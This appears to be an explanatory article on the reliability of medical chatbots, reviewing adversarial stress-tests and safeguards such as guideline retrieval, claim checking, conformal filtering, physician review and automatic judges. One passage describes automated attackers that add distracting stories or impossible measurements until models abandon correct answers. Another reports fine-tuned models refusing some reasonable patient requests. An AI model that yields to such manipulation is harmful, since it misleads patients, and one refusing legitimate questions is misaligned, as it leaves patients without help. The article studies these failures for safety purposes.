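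Training also worked. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 300 illogical requests paired with clear refusals, it refused all 100 similar requests about cancer drugs, up from 12. But it complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B complied with only 12. The researchers consider this an acceptable balance because the models explained their refusals, but patients with valid questions might disagree. All these models are old. The result matters here mainly because the models had the relevant knowledge and didn't use it, a failure that a test made up of sensible questions can't detect.

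Pan and colleagues also built automated attackers that rewrote questions a model had already answered correctly. An attacker could add a distracting story, a misleading suggestion or a physiologically impossible measurement, and it had up to five rounds to make the model fail. The median model changed 94% of its correct exam answers to wrong ones. The most robust model, o4-mini, changed 69%. On the open-ended HealthBench cases, the six best models failed 76% of the time on average.

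The attacker kept trying until something worked, so patients wouldn't experience these rates. If each attempt independently succeeded 43% of the time, at least one of five would succeed 94% of the time. But most of the models failed within three rounds, so individual attacks were fairly effective. Real patients do add irrelevant stories and repeat what a relative told them, though rarely to make the model fail. A model trained and scored only on clean questions could handle these additions poorly without its developers knowing.

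### Checking answers against clinical guidelines

Developers can also add safeguards that act when the model answers a patient. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* points out that these work even with commercial models that outsiders can't retrain.

A fairly simple safeguard is to have the model search clinical guidelines before it answers. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, this cut the hallucination rate from 42% to 4%, according to an automatic judge. The evidence is weaker than it appears, because the researchers calibrated the judge against ratings from experts who could tell which answers had used the guidelines. The researchers still recommend that physicians oversee the answers because some errors remained.

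A stricter method checks each claim after the model has answered and rewrites any that the guidelines contradict. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested this with four European heart guidelines. Checking and rewriting settled on a final answer in 85% to 95% of cases, but the rewriting introduced 35% of the genuine errors in those answers. Of 76 claims in the final answers that the checker marked as contradicted, 27 were correct.

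Checking claims against medical guidelines should be good at catching wrong doses, thresholds and drug classes, because guidelines often state these explicitly. The checks require extra searches and model calls for every answer, and someone has to keep the guidelines up to date. They are much less useful when no guideline covers the question, and like other claim checks, they don't detect missing warnings.

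### Deleting doubtful claims with a statistical guarantee

The filter that Cherian and colleagues tested on MedLFQA deletes doubtful claims instead of rewriting them. It is a conformal method, which means its guarantee comes from how it sets the cut-off for deletion.

Suppose developers have 99 answers with every claim labelled true or false, and a program that gives each claim a confidence score. For each answer, they find the lowest cut-off that would remove all the false claims. They then sort the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest and use the 90th for new answers. If a new question comes from the same source as the old ones, the cut-off its answer needs is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions in the ranking, so the chosen cut-off has at least a 90% chance of removing every false claim.

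This guarantee is an average over all questions, so the method could do much worse than 90% on the most dangerous ones. Cherian and colleagues reduce this problem by calibrating for separate groups, such as medical topics, but the guarantee still requires new questions and answers to resemble the labelled ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this requirement on biographies, mathematics and general questions in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* The share of error-free answers could fall below the promised level when they calibrated the filter on another model's claims, and it fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. A developer who updates the chatbot would therefore need to calibrate the filter again.

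The filter can run with little computation, since Chen, Chen and colleagues found that small entailment models scored claims about as well as language models that needed over 100 times as much. The bigger problem is lost information, because filtering to meet a 90% guarantee removed most of the claims on MedLFQA. An answer with no claims left also counts as free of errors, so *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports how many answers keep at least one claim.

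Conformal methods could take severity into account, because Cherian and colleagues' mathematics allows other measures of harm, including ones that count a wrong dose more than a wrong date. But the mathematics assumes that deleting a claim never makes an answer worse. That is false in medicine, where deleting "don't take this if you are pregnant" could make an otherwise accurate answer dangerous. *Conformal Policy Control* can handle some measures that can get worse after a deletion, such as the share of remaining claims that are false, but this share doesn't count missing warnings.

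### Review by physicians

A physician who reads the whole answer can catch missing warnings, advice that doesn't suit the patient, and advice buried under other details. The other safeguards don't handle these problems well. Physician review is expensive, so a developer might reduce it as evidence builds up.

Suppose an AI can prescribe acne creams without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

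The early stages can reveal common problems but not rare ones. Even if the physician found no errors in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 cases without an error, it could still be as high as 0.6%, and there would be a 61% chance that an error affecting one patient in 1,000 had not yet appeared. That may be acceptable for acne creams, where most mistakes are minor and reversible, but the same schedule would be much riskier for blood thinners or insulin. A patient may also have used the wrong treatment before the physician reviews the decision.

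These figures hold only if the physician notices every error, which is optimistic. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model's help. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one. That works out to about 110 of their 736 answers corrected and about 20 changed from right to wrong. Approving a chatbot's replies is a different task, but a reviewer who sees a plausible answer first could be misled in the same way.

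### The case for automatic judges

Physicians can't read everything that chatbots tell patients. In a week, 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health. If each received only one answer, and a physician spent one minute on each answer, the reading would take 125,000 physicians working full time. An automatic judge can check every answer, and on some tasks the best judges agree with physicians nearly as often as physicians agree with each other.

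Without an automatic judge, many patients would realistically use the same model with no checks. Others would get no advice at all, perhaps because they can't afford an appointment or have to wait weeks for one. In these cases, a judge that catches only half of the dangerous errors is still clearly useful. Developers can also combine methods, for example by having a judge screen every answer and a physician review those about high-risk drugs or possible emergencies.

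Patients can also use search engines and health websites, and Bean and colleagues' control group did at least as well with these as other participants did with chatbots. A judge could therefore make a chatbot's answers more accurate and still leave patients worse off, if a high factuality score led them to rely on the chatbot instead of a source they use more effectively.
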